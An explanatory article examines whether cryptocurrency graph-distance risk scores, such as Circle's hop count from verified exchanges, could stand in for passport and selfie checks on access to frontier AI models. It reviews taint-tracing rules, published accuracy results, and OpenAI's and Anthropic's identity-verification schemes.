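# Distance from verified intermediaries as a substitute for identity checks on AI compute and model access

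## What is graph-distance scoring, and why might it be used to control access to AI?

Graph-distance scoring rates an account by its position in a network of payments. An analyst treats accounts as points and payments as links, chooses a set of accounts of interest, and counts the fewest links between any other account and the nearest member of that set. The method comes from anti-money-laundering (AML) work, the rules and techniques financial firms use to detect and refuse the proceeds of crime, and in particular from cryptocurrency tracing. One version measures how far an account is from a business that has checked its customers' identities. This gives an outsider some idea of whether anyone could identify the account's owner, without the outsider having to ask for a name. Sellers of artificial intelligence have begun asking some customers for passports and selfies, and many of them object,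 which has prompted interest in whether a score could partly replace these checks.

### Wallets, ledgers and hops

Here, a cryptocurrency wallet means an address, a long string of characters that can receive and send coins. Anyone can create one in seconds without revealing who they are. The address is a pseudonym, since it stays the same from one payment to the next but carries no name. A public ledger, the blockchain, records payments between addresses, so anyone can see which address paid which. *RiskSEA* (Agarwal et al., 2024), a fraud-detection paper from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, contrasts this with ordinary banking, where the ledger is private and nobody can open an account until the bank approves. The bank knows who its customers are, but outsiders can't see their payments.

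Payments can be linked to names through centralised exchanges, which are companies that hold customers' coins and swap them for dollars, euros or other coins. Exchanges handle far more transactions than a typical user does, and according to *Percolation framework reveals limits of privacy* (2020), nearly all of them now have know-your-customer policies that require passport information. A know-your-customer check (KYC) is a seller's verification of who a customer is, usually from identity documents or company records. An investigator who traces a payment to an exchange can therefore ask the exchange who the customer is. *The Bisq Decentralised Exchange* (2020) describes how commercial tracing tools exploit this by automatically pointing analysts to centralised services that may hold personal data on a user or the user's close contacts.

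Suppose an exchange pays coins to wallet A, A then pays B, and B pays C. In the transfer graph, where accounts are nodes and payments are links, each payment is one hop. A wallet's score is its number of hops from the exchange, so A scores one, B two and C three. Only the shortest route counts, so if the exchange later pays C directly, C's score drops from three to one, whatever C did before. A fourth wallet, D, has no score because no chain of payments connects it to the exchange.

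Circle, the company behind the dollar-backed coin USDC, proposed a score of this kind in *Transaction Proximity* (2025). It counts hops from centralised exchanges and labels any wallet within one hop "easily attainable identity" (EAI), because the exchange could probably name the owner. It can't always do so, because a customer can tell the exchange to send coins to somebody else's wallet, and the exchange then knows who requested the payment but not who received it. At two hops, if the exchange sent coins to A and A sent coins to B, an investigator has to get A's name from the exchange and then get A to say who B is. Each further hop adds another wallet owner to identify, who may be unwilling to help, or abroad, or A using a new address.

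### Two meanings of guilt by association

People use the phrase "guilt by association" for two different scores, which start from opposite lists.

One kind of graph-distance score measures how close an account is to known crimes, and closeness counts against the account. *GuiltyWalker* (Oliveira, Aparício and colleagues, 2021) measured how far Bitcoin transactions lay from others already marked as illicit, using random walks over the transaction graph, which are paths that pick each next link by chance. Adding these distances to an existing machine-learning detector raised its performance on illicit transactions by about five percentage points. The gain mattered most during the shutdown of a black market, when the older detector did badly.

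The other approach measures a wallet's distance from verified intermediaries, which are businesses such as regulated exchanges that have checked their own customers. Greater distance counts against the wallet because no reputable business can say whose it is, not because anyone alleges that it has handled illicit money.

The crime-based and exchange-based scores can disagree about the same wallet. Suppose a thief sends stolen coins to wallet A in the earlier example. A is now one hop from a criminal and one hop from an exchange, so it looks suspicious on the crime-based score but not on the exchange-based score. Wallet D has no path to a criminal or an exchange, so it looks clean on the first score and gets the most suspicious possible result on the second. Its owner may be a careful fraudster, or someone who earns and spends coins inside a small closed group that never uses an exchange.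 The exchange-based score is the relevant one for access to AI because it stands in for an identity check and doesn't require a list of past offenders, which a seller meeting a new customer seldom has.

### How companies sell frontier AI, and why they want names

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Customers can rent compute, which is processing capacity on AI chips, from a cloud provider and use it to run what they like, including training their own model. They can also buy API access, which lets them send requests to the servers of the company that owns a model. Each request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Or they can open an account in an app. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists products of the last two kinds: a Developer Platform for programmers, and Free, Pro and Max plans for consumers and Team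 and Enterprise plans for businesses. Some customers go through resellers instead. A model router, for example, passes its customers' requests on to several companies' models, and those companies may never deal with the people who wrote the requests.

Sellers want to know their customers partly because they often can't tell from the text of a request whether it is harmful. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone patching software or from someone planning to break into it. OpenAI responded with a programme that gives vetted users more freedom for security work. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check and KYC, and OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since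 1 September 2026, individuals have also had to log in with a physical security key, which ties later sessions to the person who passed the check.

AI developers give fewer users access to their stronger capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, only a handful of partners were to get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, including organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic expanded a comparable scheme in October. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) describes a scheme in which organisations apply for one of three tiers, Anthropic verifies every applicant and keeps their data to watch for misuse, and the US government takes part in reviewing the top tier.

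Access can also depend on where a company is based and who owns it. Under a usage policy in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic bars companies headquartered or incorporated in regions it does not support, as well as companies controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Governments can add further requirements, sometimes at very short notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Techzine attributed this to the company having no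 immediate way to verify who its users were, and a seller that cannot tell its customers apart cannot block only some of them.

### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI moved first, introducing a status named Verified Organization in April 2025. Developers needed it to use the company's advanced models through the API, and had to provide a government-issued ID to get it, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI said at the time that it did this because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, lists the restrictions on unverified developers. Those in the lower usage tiers could not call the o3 and o4-mini models at all, while those in the top two tiers could, but without the running summaries of the model's reasoning.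 A new image model soon required verification too.

The requirements have since grown. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name, registered address, tax number and official documents, and an individual needs a physical ID and, on request, a selfie. Each person may verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to run many verified accounts or to return with a new one after a ban. Applicants who fail keep their existing access. OpenAI may also ask ordinary users for ID to confirm their eligibility for its services, and in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* it rules out exceptions.

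Anthropic began limited checks in April 2026, then wrote them into a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July. The policy lets it ask some users to verify their age or identity. The data it may collect includes an image of the ID, a photo or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates" (face measurements that software can match), as quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. The policy covers only consumer accounts, but by August Anthropic had also published instructions for verifying organisations.

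Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. Persona, an outside firm that OpenAI also uses, collects and stores the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example in an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train models on them. Who has to verify their identity is less clear. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Customers would be wise to rely on Anthropic's written instructions, which are broader and under which users may also be asked to verify when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks.

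Many of the objections concern the data itself. The Miami Herald pointed out that a user can change a stolen password but not a face, and Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when Persona deletes the documents. Some users distrust Persona because Founders Fund, an investment firm Peter Thiel co-founded, backs it. Persona's chief operating officer has replied that Thiel has no role in running the company. One developer on the OpenAI forum argued that the check breaks an Oregon law on scanning driving licences. The law lets a business scan a licence to identify a customer who pays by means other than cash, but it forbids storing or sharing the scanned data, so this objection is also mostly about retention.

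Other complaints are about the process. Developers in the same thread described failing the check because of a blurry photo, then finding that the link had expired, then being sent back to OpenAI by Persona's support desk. Another forum post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, describes a user who passed Persona's check but received neither access nor a reason. In October 2026 several holders of Russian passports reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they verified, among them a paying subscriber who lives in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers its service. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality was the cause, and Anthropic's published grounds for suspension do not mention it. These reports all come from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how often checks go wrong.

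Avis raises a different doubt, about whether identity checks catch anyone. An attacker who broke into South Korean financial firms in September 2026 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a free Chinese hacking tool named ARTEX. The security company CrowdStrike traced him through folders he had left open on the internet, not through an ID check. The word "caught" in the newsletter's subtitle is an overstatement, because CrowdStrike believes only with moderate confidence that he may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong. His case is also weak evidence about more careful attackers. His use of ARTEX supports the doubt more strongly, because no check at Anthropic, with or without documents, affects software that anyone can download.

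### A check that collects no documents

Circle intended its score for finance. Before dealing with a wallet, a firm or an automated contract could check whether the wallet was an EAI or near one, then decide what access to allow, whether to delay a withdrawal, or whether to ask for an attestation (a signed statement by one party that another has a stated property). An AI seller could in principle do the same, giving full access to customers close to a verified intermediary and setting tighter limits for those further out, or asking them for documents. Most of the complaints about data would then no longer apply to the close customers, since the AI company would not hold their passport scans or face templates, and they would not have to photograph a licence a second time.

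The exchange would still have the customer's passport on file, and a court could order the exchange to produce it. This appeals to a seller who cares about deterrence, because the customer stays anonymous to the AI company but can still be identified. But graph-distance scoring does less than the service OpenAI and Anthropic now get from Persona. A hop count doesn't show nationality, and one person with ten wallets can look like ten customers.

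No known system or published proposal uses distance from a verified intermediary to decide who may rent AI chips or call a model. Applying the score to AI would mean borrowing a method that Circle designed for wallets on a public ledger and tested only on wallets. The nearest thing in the AI market is OpenAI's screening, since 20 November 2026, of routers and other services that give users direct access to its models. This screening also relies on intermediaries, but EconoTimes mentions only duties to meet safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, not any measure of a user's distance from others.

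## How does a record of transfers become a risk score?

Many risk scores start with tracing stolen money. An analyst marks the coins from a reported theft and follows each later payment. An account's taint is the share of its money that traces back to the theft. Taint is easy to calculate until someone mixes the stolen coins with clean ones. The ledger then doesn't show which coins went where, so the analyst has to choose a rule for assigning taint.

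### Poison, haircut and first-in-first-out

Suppose a wallet, treated as a single pot like a bank account, receives 3 stolen coins, then 7 clean ones, and then spends 3. Under the poison rule, any stolen money spoils the whole pot, so all 10 coins count as stolen. Under the haircut rule, each coin counts as 30% stolen, so the payment carries 0.9 of a stolen coin and 2.1 stay in the wallet. Under first-in-first-out (FIFO), coins leave in the order they arrived, so the 3 spent coins count as stolen and the 7 left count as clean.

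| Rule | Stolen coins in the payment of 3 | Stolen coins in the 7 left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Haircut | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3 |
| First-in-first-out | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Last-in-first-out | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft*, Tironsakkul, Maarek and colleagues (2019) proposed the variant in the last row for comparison. It marks as clean the same payment that FIFO marks as tainted, even though both methods use the same ledger.

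The poison and haircut methods come from *Towards Risk Scoring of Bitcoin Transactions*, in which Möser, Böhme and Breuker asked what would happen if governments forbade businesses to accept coins previously involved in crime. A thief can create as many addresses as he likes, so a blacklist limited to his first address would be useless after one transfer, and the taint has to follow the coins. In their example, a thief steals 7 coins, which mix with clean coins over a few transactions. Poison voids 20 coins in total, while haircut voids 7.

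Under the poison rule, the amount of taint can only grow, because a transaction that mixes tainted and clean coins taints them all, and they then taint any coins they are mixed with later. The haircut rule spreads a fixed amount of taint ever more thinly. It still reaches just as many people, because, as Tironsakkul and colleagues point out, both rules mark every output of a tainted transaction and differ only in how much taint they assign.

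*Making Bitcoin Legal*, by Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, takes FIFO from Clayton's case, in which an English court decided in 1816 which deposits at a failed bank matched which withdrawals. The paper applies FIFO and haircut to the Bitcoin ledger from its first block to 2016, starting from 132 well-publicised crimes. The 2012 theft of 46,653 bitcoin from the hosting company Linode tainted 2,694,051 addresses under haircut, almost 5% of the total, and 371,544 under FIFO. The 2014 theft from Flexcoin, a company that stored customers' coins, tainted 1,429,794 accounts under haircut and 18,208 under FIFO, a nearly eighty-fold difference. Taking all the crimes together, just over 72% of accounts with a balance were clean under FIFO, and fewer than 24% were under haircut.

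Poison was not run, but the haircut figures show how many accounts it would have marked, because both methods mark the same outputs as tainted. Poison would have marked more than three quarters of the accounts holding bitcoin, which makes it useless for deciding whom to serve.

Anderson and colleagues call FIFO "very much more precise". It does flag fewer addresses, but they aren't necessarily the right ones. When a transaction merges several payments, the ledger doesn't record which coin became which, so FIFO matches them using a legal convention for sharing out losses. Whoever writes a transaction also chooses the order of its parts, so a thief who knows the rule can direct the taint away from the coins he means to keep. A practical advantage of FIFO is that an analyst can run it backwards from a coin that a customer offers. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu et al., 2026)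 still applies a FIFO-style rule to money entering and leaving mixers, services that pool many people's coins to hide where they came from.

No rule works well once tainted coins reach a busy service. In *Taint analysis of the Bitcoin network*, Povše and Hercog (2019) traced payments forward from a thief after a June 2011 theft, using one month of transactions among 505,473 addresses. They reached 227,656 of those addresses, the furthest 1,660 steps away, and concluded that the money had probably passed through an exchange. An exchange pools its customers' deposits, so taint from one customer's deposit can spread to the withdrawals of thousands of others.

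One remedy is to end the trail at any address with exceptionally heavy traffic, as Tironsakkul and colleagues do, on the assumption that the thief has cashed out. *Track me if you can* (2026) proposes encrypted tags that expire after a set number of hops. A suspect could make enough transfers for a tag to expire before he moves the money that matters, but that takes time, and he can't see whether he is carrying one.

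### A score from 0 to 100, checked at the exit

In August 2025, staff of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, proposed turning this kind of tracing into a compliance score (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets*). The score runs from 0 for dirty money to 100 for clean money. Funds score high if they come mostly from wallets on an allow list, whose owners have passed a know-your-customer check, and low if they have links to wallets on a deny list of known offenders. Authorities choose a threshold, and money that scores below it can't leave the crypto system. The proposal doesn't fix a formula for scores between 0 and 100.

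It instead describes how strict a country could be. At the strict end, a coin qualifies only if every address it has passed through belongs to someone who has passed an identity check. At the permissive end, it qualifies unless it has passed through a deny-listed address. In between, a country could, for example, require that the latest holders be on the allow list, that the coin has spent some time in an approved wallet, or that larger withdrawals have higher scores.

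The strict end looks most like distance from a verified intermediary, since it rewards a connection to checked customers. But Aldasoro and colleagues spell out that all users would still need an identity check, including people who hold coins in their own wallets without an exchange. A score that replaced some checks would have to be nearer the middle, where an unchecked wallet can get credit for the checked wallets around it.

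The proposal applies the score at "off-ramps", the points where people exchange crypto for ordinary money, because the firms there can be held responsible. A bank that moves money between two accounts can check both customers and answer for the result. On a public blockchain, many separate record-keepers update the ledger, and no single one of them answers for a payment. But someone who wants dollars in a bank account has to go through an exchange, a bank or the issuer of a dollar-backed coin, and a regulator can fine those firms for accepting tainted money. The hope is that people who expect to cash out later would then start checking the coins they accept.

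The precision of a risk score depends on how the ledger records funds. Bitcoin keeps each payment a wallet receives as a separate item until the owner spends it, so an analyst can score individual coins. Dollar-backed coins are mostly held on ledgers such as Ethereum, which record only a balance for each wallet. A coin that enters such a wallet becomes indistinguishable from the rest, so the analyst has to score the whole wallet based on the other wallets it has transacted with. This limitation matters because dollar-backed coins made up about 63% of illicit crypto transactions in 2024, according to industry figures cited in the paper.

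### Letting a score spread through the graph

One way to score a wallet by its links to other accounts is to count hops, as Circle does. Another is to give known accounts fixed scores, then repeatedly set every other account's score to the average of its neighbours' scores until the scores stop changing.

In a simple example, four accounts form a row: a known thief, A, B and an exchange. The thief's risk is fixed at 1 and the exchange's at 0. A and B start at 0, and in each round their new scores are the average of the previous scores of the two accounts beside them. In the first round, A rises to 0.5 and B stays at 0. In the second, B rises to 0.25, the average of A's 0.5 and the exchange's 0. In the third, A rises to 0.625, the average of the thief's 1 and B's 0.25. The scores eventually settle at two thirds for A and one third for B.

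If A also deals with two more accounts known to be clean, its score falls to about 0.29 and B's to 0.14. If A instead deals with a second thief, its score rises to 0.8 and B's to 0.4. The hop counts are the same in all three versions, with A one hop from a thief and B two. An average carries more information than a hop count because it includes every link, not only the shortest route, but an account can also lower it more easily by dealing with respectable accounts.

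PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, is a popular method related to averaging. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (Li and Laux, 2026) applies a version of it to Bitcoin, in which each account divides its score equally among the accounts it pays. An account's new score is 0.85 times the total it receives, plus a small baseline that every account gets. This score measures importance. To measure suspicion instead, an analyst gives the baseline only to known high-risk accounts, so that all the score in the network starts with them. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) does this with bank transfers, and *MPOCryptoML* (2025) spreads scores in a similar way from several starting accounts at once to look for crypto laundering.

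Li and Laux also count the hops from each account to the nearest known illicit address, and code an account as −1 if it has no path to one. Anyone using the number has to treat −1 as a missing path, not as a distance shorter than zero.

Some scores combine the amounts transferred with distance from the source. Povše and Hercog averaged two methods of tracing taint from a theft. The first passes taint along in proportion to the money sent, so a thief can defeat it by splitting the stolen money into tiny pieces. The second divides taint by the number of steps from the thief, who can defeat it by building a long chain of wallets. The average left substantial taint on about 400 of the 227,656 addresses that the stolen money had reached. The figure is rough because they judged it from the shape of a graph and had no independent list of accomplices to check it against.

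Möser and colleagues had earlier tried a score that rewards closeness to a clean source, in this case newly mined bitcoins, which have no history. The score traces a coin's ancestry and adds up the share of value that was freshly mined at each step, with the weight halving from full at one step back to a sixteenth at five. A high score was supposed to mean low risk. In two of the three thefts with usable data, the stolen coins scored lower than the comparison group, as intended. In the third they scored higher (0.103 against 0.058), perhaps because the victim had mined many of the coins himself. The researchers said they couldn't build a working model from so little data.

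Other methods can produce a score without a list of criminals or exchanges. *RiskProp* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people with something to hide use an account only a few times. It rates each Ethereum payment from −1 to 1 according to how many payments its sender has made and its recipient has received, on a logarithmic scale. It then updates three quantities in turn until they stop changing: how trustworthy the recipient looks, how reliable the sender looks, and how much confidence the payment's rating deserves. Each sender then gets a risk score from 0 to 10. In the paper's example, an exchange scored 0.5 and two phishing accounts scored 7.7 and 8.8. The assumption puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because their first payments look much like a thief's.

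*GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) scores the pattern of transfers around an account. Smurfing means breaking up a large sum and sending the pieces through helpers to avoid notice. If A pays B, C and D, and all three pay E, the pattern is pure smurfing and scores 1, because every helper is linked to E and none are linked to each other. If B also pays C, one of the three possible links among the helpers exists, and the score drops to about 0.67. The method needs only an account's neighbours and their neighbours, and an investigator can see why it raised an alarm.

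### How accurate are the scores?

Published results look much better for following a known theft than for judging an unknown account. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) tested a tool, FPTracer, that recovered 98.6% of the labelled laundering addresses in its test set and reached 94.2% of the labelled destinations. Neither percentage would fall if the tool also included innocent addresses.

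*CryptoFlowBench* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that uses 22 documented thefts and hacks, including the one at the exchange Bybit, and penalises wrong turns. No existing method did best on all four of its tasks. Ordinary classifiers were good at choosing the next step, but over several hops an early mistake makes the later steps wrong too. Fixed taint rules can lead a trace through busy services unrelated to the case. The paper's own AI agent, which can backtrack from a bad trail, beat the best rival by 70% on a combined measure of how completely and cleanly it rebuilt the path.

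Someone deciding whether to accept a new customer has no known theft to trace from. The closest test of that situation uses Elliptic++, a public dataset of about 823,000 Bitcoin addresses, some labelled licit or illicit. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged addresses that are illicit with the share of illicit addresses that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) showed that earlier high scores depended on information from after the moment of prediction, because the dataset summarises all of each address's activity. The standard split between training and test data also ignores the order in which addresses appeared. When a leading model was given none of the later information and was tested on later addresses, its F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and it no longer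 beat a much simpler model.

The evidence on network position is mixed. Li and Laux found that adding network measures improved detection on Elliptic++. They trained on earlier periods and tested on later ones, but they added their measures to the dataset's original features, which Liang and colleagues found to contain future information. In *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering*, Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 97 papers, ran their own comparison on Bitcoin and simulated bank data, and also found that network information helps. They warned that public datasets can make results look better than they are.

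Liang and colleagues cite a stricter experiment that used only links visible at the time, run on the related Elliptic dataset of transactions. Graph features alone reached an average precision of 0.05, and adding them to the other features made no difference. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of illicit cases, which was around 5% in the dataset's later periods, so the graph features may have had almost no predictive value. The experiment covers one set of features on one dataset, but it is a good reason to distrust the larger gains until someone repeats them without the leak.

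Even a score that ranks accounts well needs a cut-off, and cut-offs become outdated. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, weighted a missed crime 10 or 25 times as heavily as a false alarm. They chose the cut-off with the lowest total loss on past Bitcoin data, then applied it to later transactions. Illicit transactions had fallen from 14.3% of the labelled total to 5.3%, and losses were often close to double, or more than double, those under a cut-off chosen with hindsight. A rule such as "accept anyone within two hops" could have the same problem if the mix of users changed.

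### What the methods assume

All these methods assume a complete record of transfers. If a payment is missing, taint disappears at the gap, and the hop count is too high or can't be calculated because there is no path. Public blockchains are nearly complete, but exchanges can move money between their own customers without recording the transfer on the ledger. For this reason, Aldasoro and colleagues expect criminals to respond to scoring by moving to mixers and unregulated exchanges. They think investigators could spot systematic evasion and count it against a wallet.

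The methods also assume that a transfer moves a quantity from one account to another, leaving the sender with less and the recipient with more. Haircut and FIFO depend on this directly, because they divide up a fixed number of stolen coins. Counting hops doesn't use amounts, but it still relies on each link meaning that something of value changed hands. The assumption already holds less well when people swap one kind of coin for another. Fu et al. handle a swap by following whatever comes out of it. *Tracing Money Flows in the Multi-Token Cryptocurrency Network* (2026) describes tracing across several coins as underexplored, since the early rules were written only for Bitcoin.

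Labelled starting points are hard to get. In the Elliptic data, investigators could label only 23% of transactions, and marked 2.2% of the total as illicit. RiskProp and GARG-AML can score accounts without labels, but testing whether those scores meant anything still required them. Lists of exchanges are also incomplete. Li and Laux describe a 2017 study of unlabelled addresses that sat between one exchange payment and another. A classifier identified about half of them as exchanges, compared with 18% of ordinary unlabelled addresses, which suggests that many were the exchanges' own unlisted wallets. A customer paid from such a wallet would appear further from an exchange than they are.

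Labels also arrive late. A merchant can check a coin, find it clean and accept it, then learn the next day that a victim has reported it stolen.

Finally, a risk score only has an effect if someone can refuse the coins when their holder tries to spend or exchange them. Möser and colleagues thought blacklists could work on a decentralised currency because the businesses that accept it are centralised and courts can reach them. Under the scheme Anderson and colleagues sketch, a customer who deposits coins at an exchange would lose 8.4% of them to the victim if 8.4% were stolen. A score can't stop a thief from moving coins between his own wallets, because those transfers don't go through an exchange.

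## How well does distance from an exchange separate wrongdoers from ordinary users?

Distance from an exchange separates known attackers from ordinary users only weakly. In the main published test, Circle applied its Transaction Proximity score to the Ethereum blockchain. It found that 83% of attackers' wallets had never received money directly from an exchange, but the same was true of 44% of ordinary wallets with large balances. Scammers' wallets can appear closer to an exchange than attackers' wallets, because many victims pay scammers directly from exchange accounts.

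### How Circle measures distance

Circle researchers Liao, Zeng, Belenkiy and Hirshman used Ethereum transfers from the network's launch until 31 May 2024. They drew a link from wallet A to wallet B if A had sent B at least $10 in total, counting only ether (Ethereum's own coin) and two major dollar-backed coins, USDC and USDT. The resulting graph had 206 million wallets and 442 million links.

The links have a direction, from payer to recipient. If EX is the set of known exchange wallets, the distance of a wallet v is

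d(v) = min over e in EX of shortest_path_length(v, e)

The distance of a wallet v is the number of hops between it and the nearest exchange wallet. A wallet is an "easily attainable identity" (EAI) if its distance is 0 or 1. Only the exchanges' own wallets have a distance of 0.

A breadth-first search finds all the distances in one pass. It starts at every exchange wallet at once and gives each wallet one hop away a distance of one. Wallets linked to those get a distance of two unless they already have a number, and so on. The first number a wallet gets is always its shortest distance. To save computing time, the researchers stopped after five hops, so their "more than five hops" group includes both wallets six hops away and wallets with no path to an exchange.

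The paper contradicts itself on which way the payments have to run. The formula measures paths from a wallet to an exchange, so a wallet would qualify by paying one. Under the text and the sample code, a wallet qualifies if an exchange has paid it. The published results probably follow the text, because a search that follows payments forward from the exchanges finds the wallets they paid. A thief who sends stolen coins to an exchange to cash out, but has never withdrawn coins from one, is an EAI under the formula but not under the text.

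Circle tested three ways of publishing the list of EAIs so that automated contracts could use it:

- **A list on the blockchain.** Anyone can audit it, and checking a wallet costs about 3 cents. Adding each wallet costs about $2.30, however, which comes to more than $8 million for the 3.7 million EAIs that Circle counted among USDC holders.
- **A private list with signed attestations.** Someone keeps the list elsewhere and gives each qualifying user a signed statement to show. Updates cost nothing on the blockchain, but everyone has to trust whoever keeps the list, and outsiders can't inspect it.
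- **A Merkle tree.** This method combines the whole list, through repeated scrambling of pairs of entries, into one short code that goes on the blockchain. A user proves membership by supplying the few intermediate codes (about 21 for a list of 2.25 million) that connect their own entry to the published one. Each update costs a dollar or two however many wallets it adds, and each check costs about 49 cents.

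An AI company that takes payment in the ordinary way would have no contract to run, so the signed attestation is the closest fit.

### Most attackers fail the check, and so do many ordinary users

Circle found 1,226,629 wallets that had ever held more than $10,000 in USDC, a threshold it took from US rules on reporting cash transactions. Of these, 687,444 (56%) were EAIs. Including wallets one hop from an EAI raised the share to 88%.

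Circle also reported that 91% of USDC transfers above $2,000 involved at least one EAI, and called this evidence that large payments are highly traceable. This is weaker evidence than it seems because a transfer counts even if only one side is an EAI. If 56% of wallets are EAIs and wallets pay each other at random, about 81% of transfers will involve at least one. A payment from a victim's wallet to a thief's counts if only the victim's is an EAI, even though an investigator can then easily find the victim's name but not the thief's.

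Circle's sample of wrongdoers was 431 wallets publicly labelled "exploiter" on Dune Analytics, a site for analysing blockchain data. An exploiter takes money by using a flaw in financial software that runs on a blockchain. All the wallets dated from after May 2022, when, according to Circle, large exchanges began to require identity checks or made them much stricter. About 83% of the wallets were not EAIs, and 21% were more than five hops away.

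The flag "not an EAI" appears on 83% of exploiters and 44% of ordinary large wallets. Its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears on wrongdoers than on ordinary users, is therefore about 1.9. The flag almost doubles the odds that a wallet belongs to an exploiter, whereas a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

Whether doubled odds are worth acting on depends on how rare exploiters are. Suppose all 431 exploiters were among the 1,226,629 large wallets. About 1 wallet in 2,800 would then belong to an exploiter. The check would flag 539,185 wallets, of which about 358, or 1 in 1,500, would belong to exploiters. A firm that refused every flagged wallet would turn away about 1,500 ordinary ones for each exploiter it stopped, and would still let in the other 73 exploiters.

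On these numbers, a pass is more informative than a fail, so the score is more useful for deciding whom to leave alone than whom to suspect. Exploiters pass 17% of the time and ordinary large wallets 56%, so a pass cuts the odds that a wallet belongs to an exploiter to less than a third of what they were. About 1 in 9,400 passing wallets would belong to an exploiter.

The calculation treats two separate samples as one population, and the true number of wrongdoers is unknown, though certainly far more than 431. *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones* (2024) found 145,654 scammers' addresses on a single Ethereum trading service, Uniswap, by looking for one kind of fraud, in which the scammer launches a new token, waits for people to buy it and withdraws the money backing it, all within a day. But even if 1% of large wallets belonged to wrongdoers and they failed the check as often as Circle's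 exploiters did, only about 1 flagged wallet in 50 would be a wrongdoer's.

### Is the comparison fair?

With 431 wallets, chance alone could move the 83% by three or four points either way, which would leave the likelihood ratio between 1.8 and 2.0. The bigger uncertainty is whether the exploiters and the ordinary wallets are alike in other ways.

The ordinary and exploiter wallets probably differ in age. The ordinary wallets date from any time since Ethereum began, so some have had years to receive a payment from an exchange. The exploiter wallets all come from the last two years of the data, and attackers may have abandoned some after a single attack. Part of the gap may therefore exist only because older and busier wallets are more likely to have dealt with an exchange. A fairer test would compare new exploiter wallets with new ordinary ones, and the gap might well be smaller. An AI company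 would have the same problem with new customers, who have little history whether or not they are honest.

On the other hand, counting wallets instead of people may make the score look worse than it is. Someone who withdraws coins from an exchange to one wallet and then moves them to a second owns one wallet that passes and one that fails. This may be why so many large wallets are exactly one hop from an EAI. If a seller let customers choose which wallet to show, fewer than 44% of honest customers would fail, but dishonest customers would have the same choice.

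Circle's counts also show a clear trend in distance by wallet balance, although Circle describes the distances as relatively consistent across wallet sizes. The last two columns of the table show Circle's exploiter percentages (83% and 21%) divided by the share of ordinary wallets in each row that get the same flag.

| Highest USDC balance | Ordinary wallets | Share that are EAIs | Share more than 5 hops from an EAI | Likelihood ratio, "not an EAI" | Likelihood ratio, "more than 5 hops" |
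|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to $1,000 | 4,850,334 | 37.5% | 13.9% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| $1,000 to $100,000 | 3,280,785 | 51.1% | 7.0% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| $100,000 to $10 million | 299,773 | 54.3% | 2.9% | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| Over $10 million | 8,440 | 57.0% | 2.6% | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| All | 8,439,332 | 43.4% | 10.8% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Among the smallest holders, nearly two thirds fail the EAI test and the likelihood ratio drops to 1.3. This row is the most relevant to AI subscriptions and small API accounts, whose owners may spend tens of dollars a month. The comparison is rough because Circle doesn't break down its exploiters by balance, and people who steal millions seldom have small wallets.

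### Wallets more than five hops away

A stricter rule would flag only the most distant wallets. For the whole population of USDC holders this hardly helps. The likelihood ratio is again about 1.9, and the rule would flag 910,102 wallets to catch about 91 exploiters, or 1 in 10,000. (That is worse than the earlier 1 in 1,500 only because this population includes millions of small wallets.)

The rule works better on wallets that had ever held more than $100,000, because only 8,846 of them were in the distant group. If every exploiter had held that much, about 1 in 100 flagged wallets would belong to an exploiter, which would be good enough for deciding whom to look at more closely. The rule would still miss 79% of exploiters.

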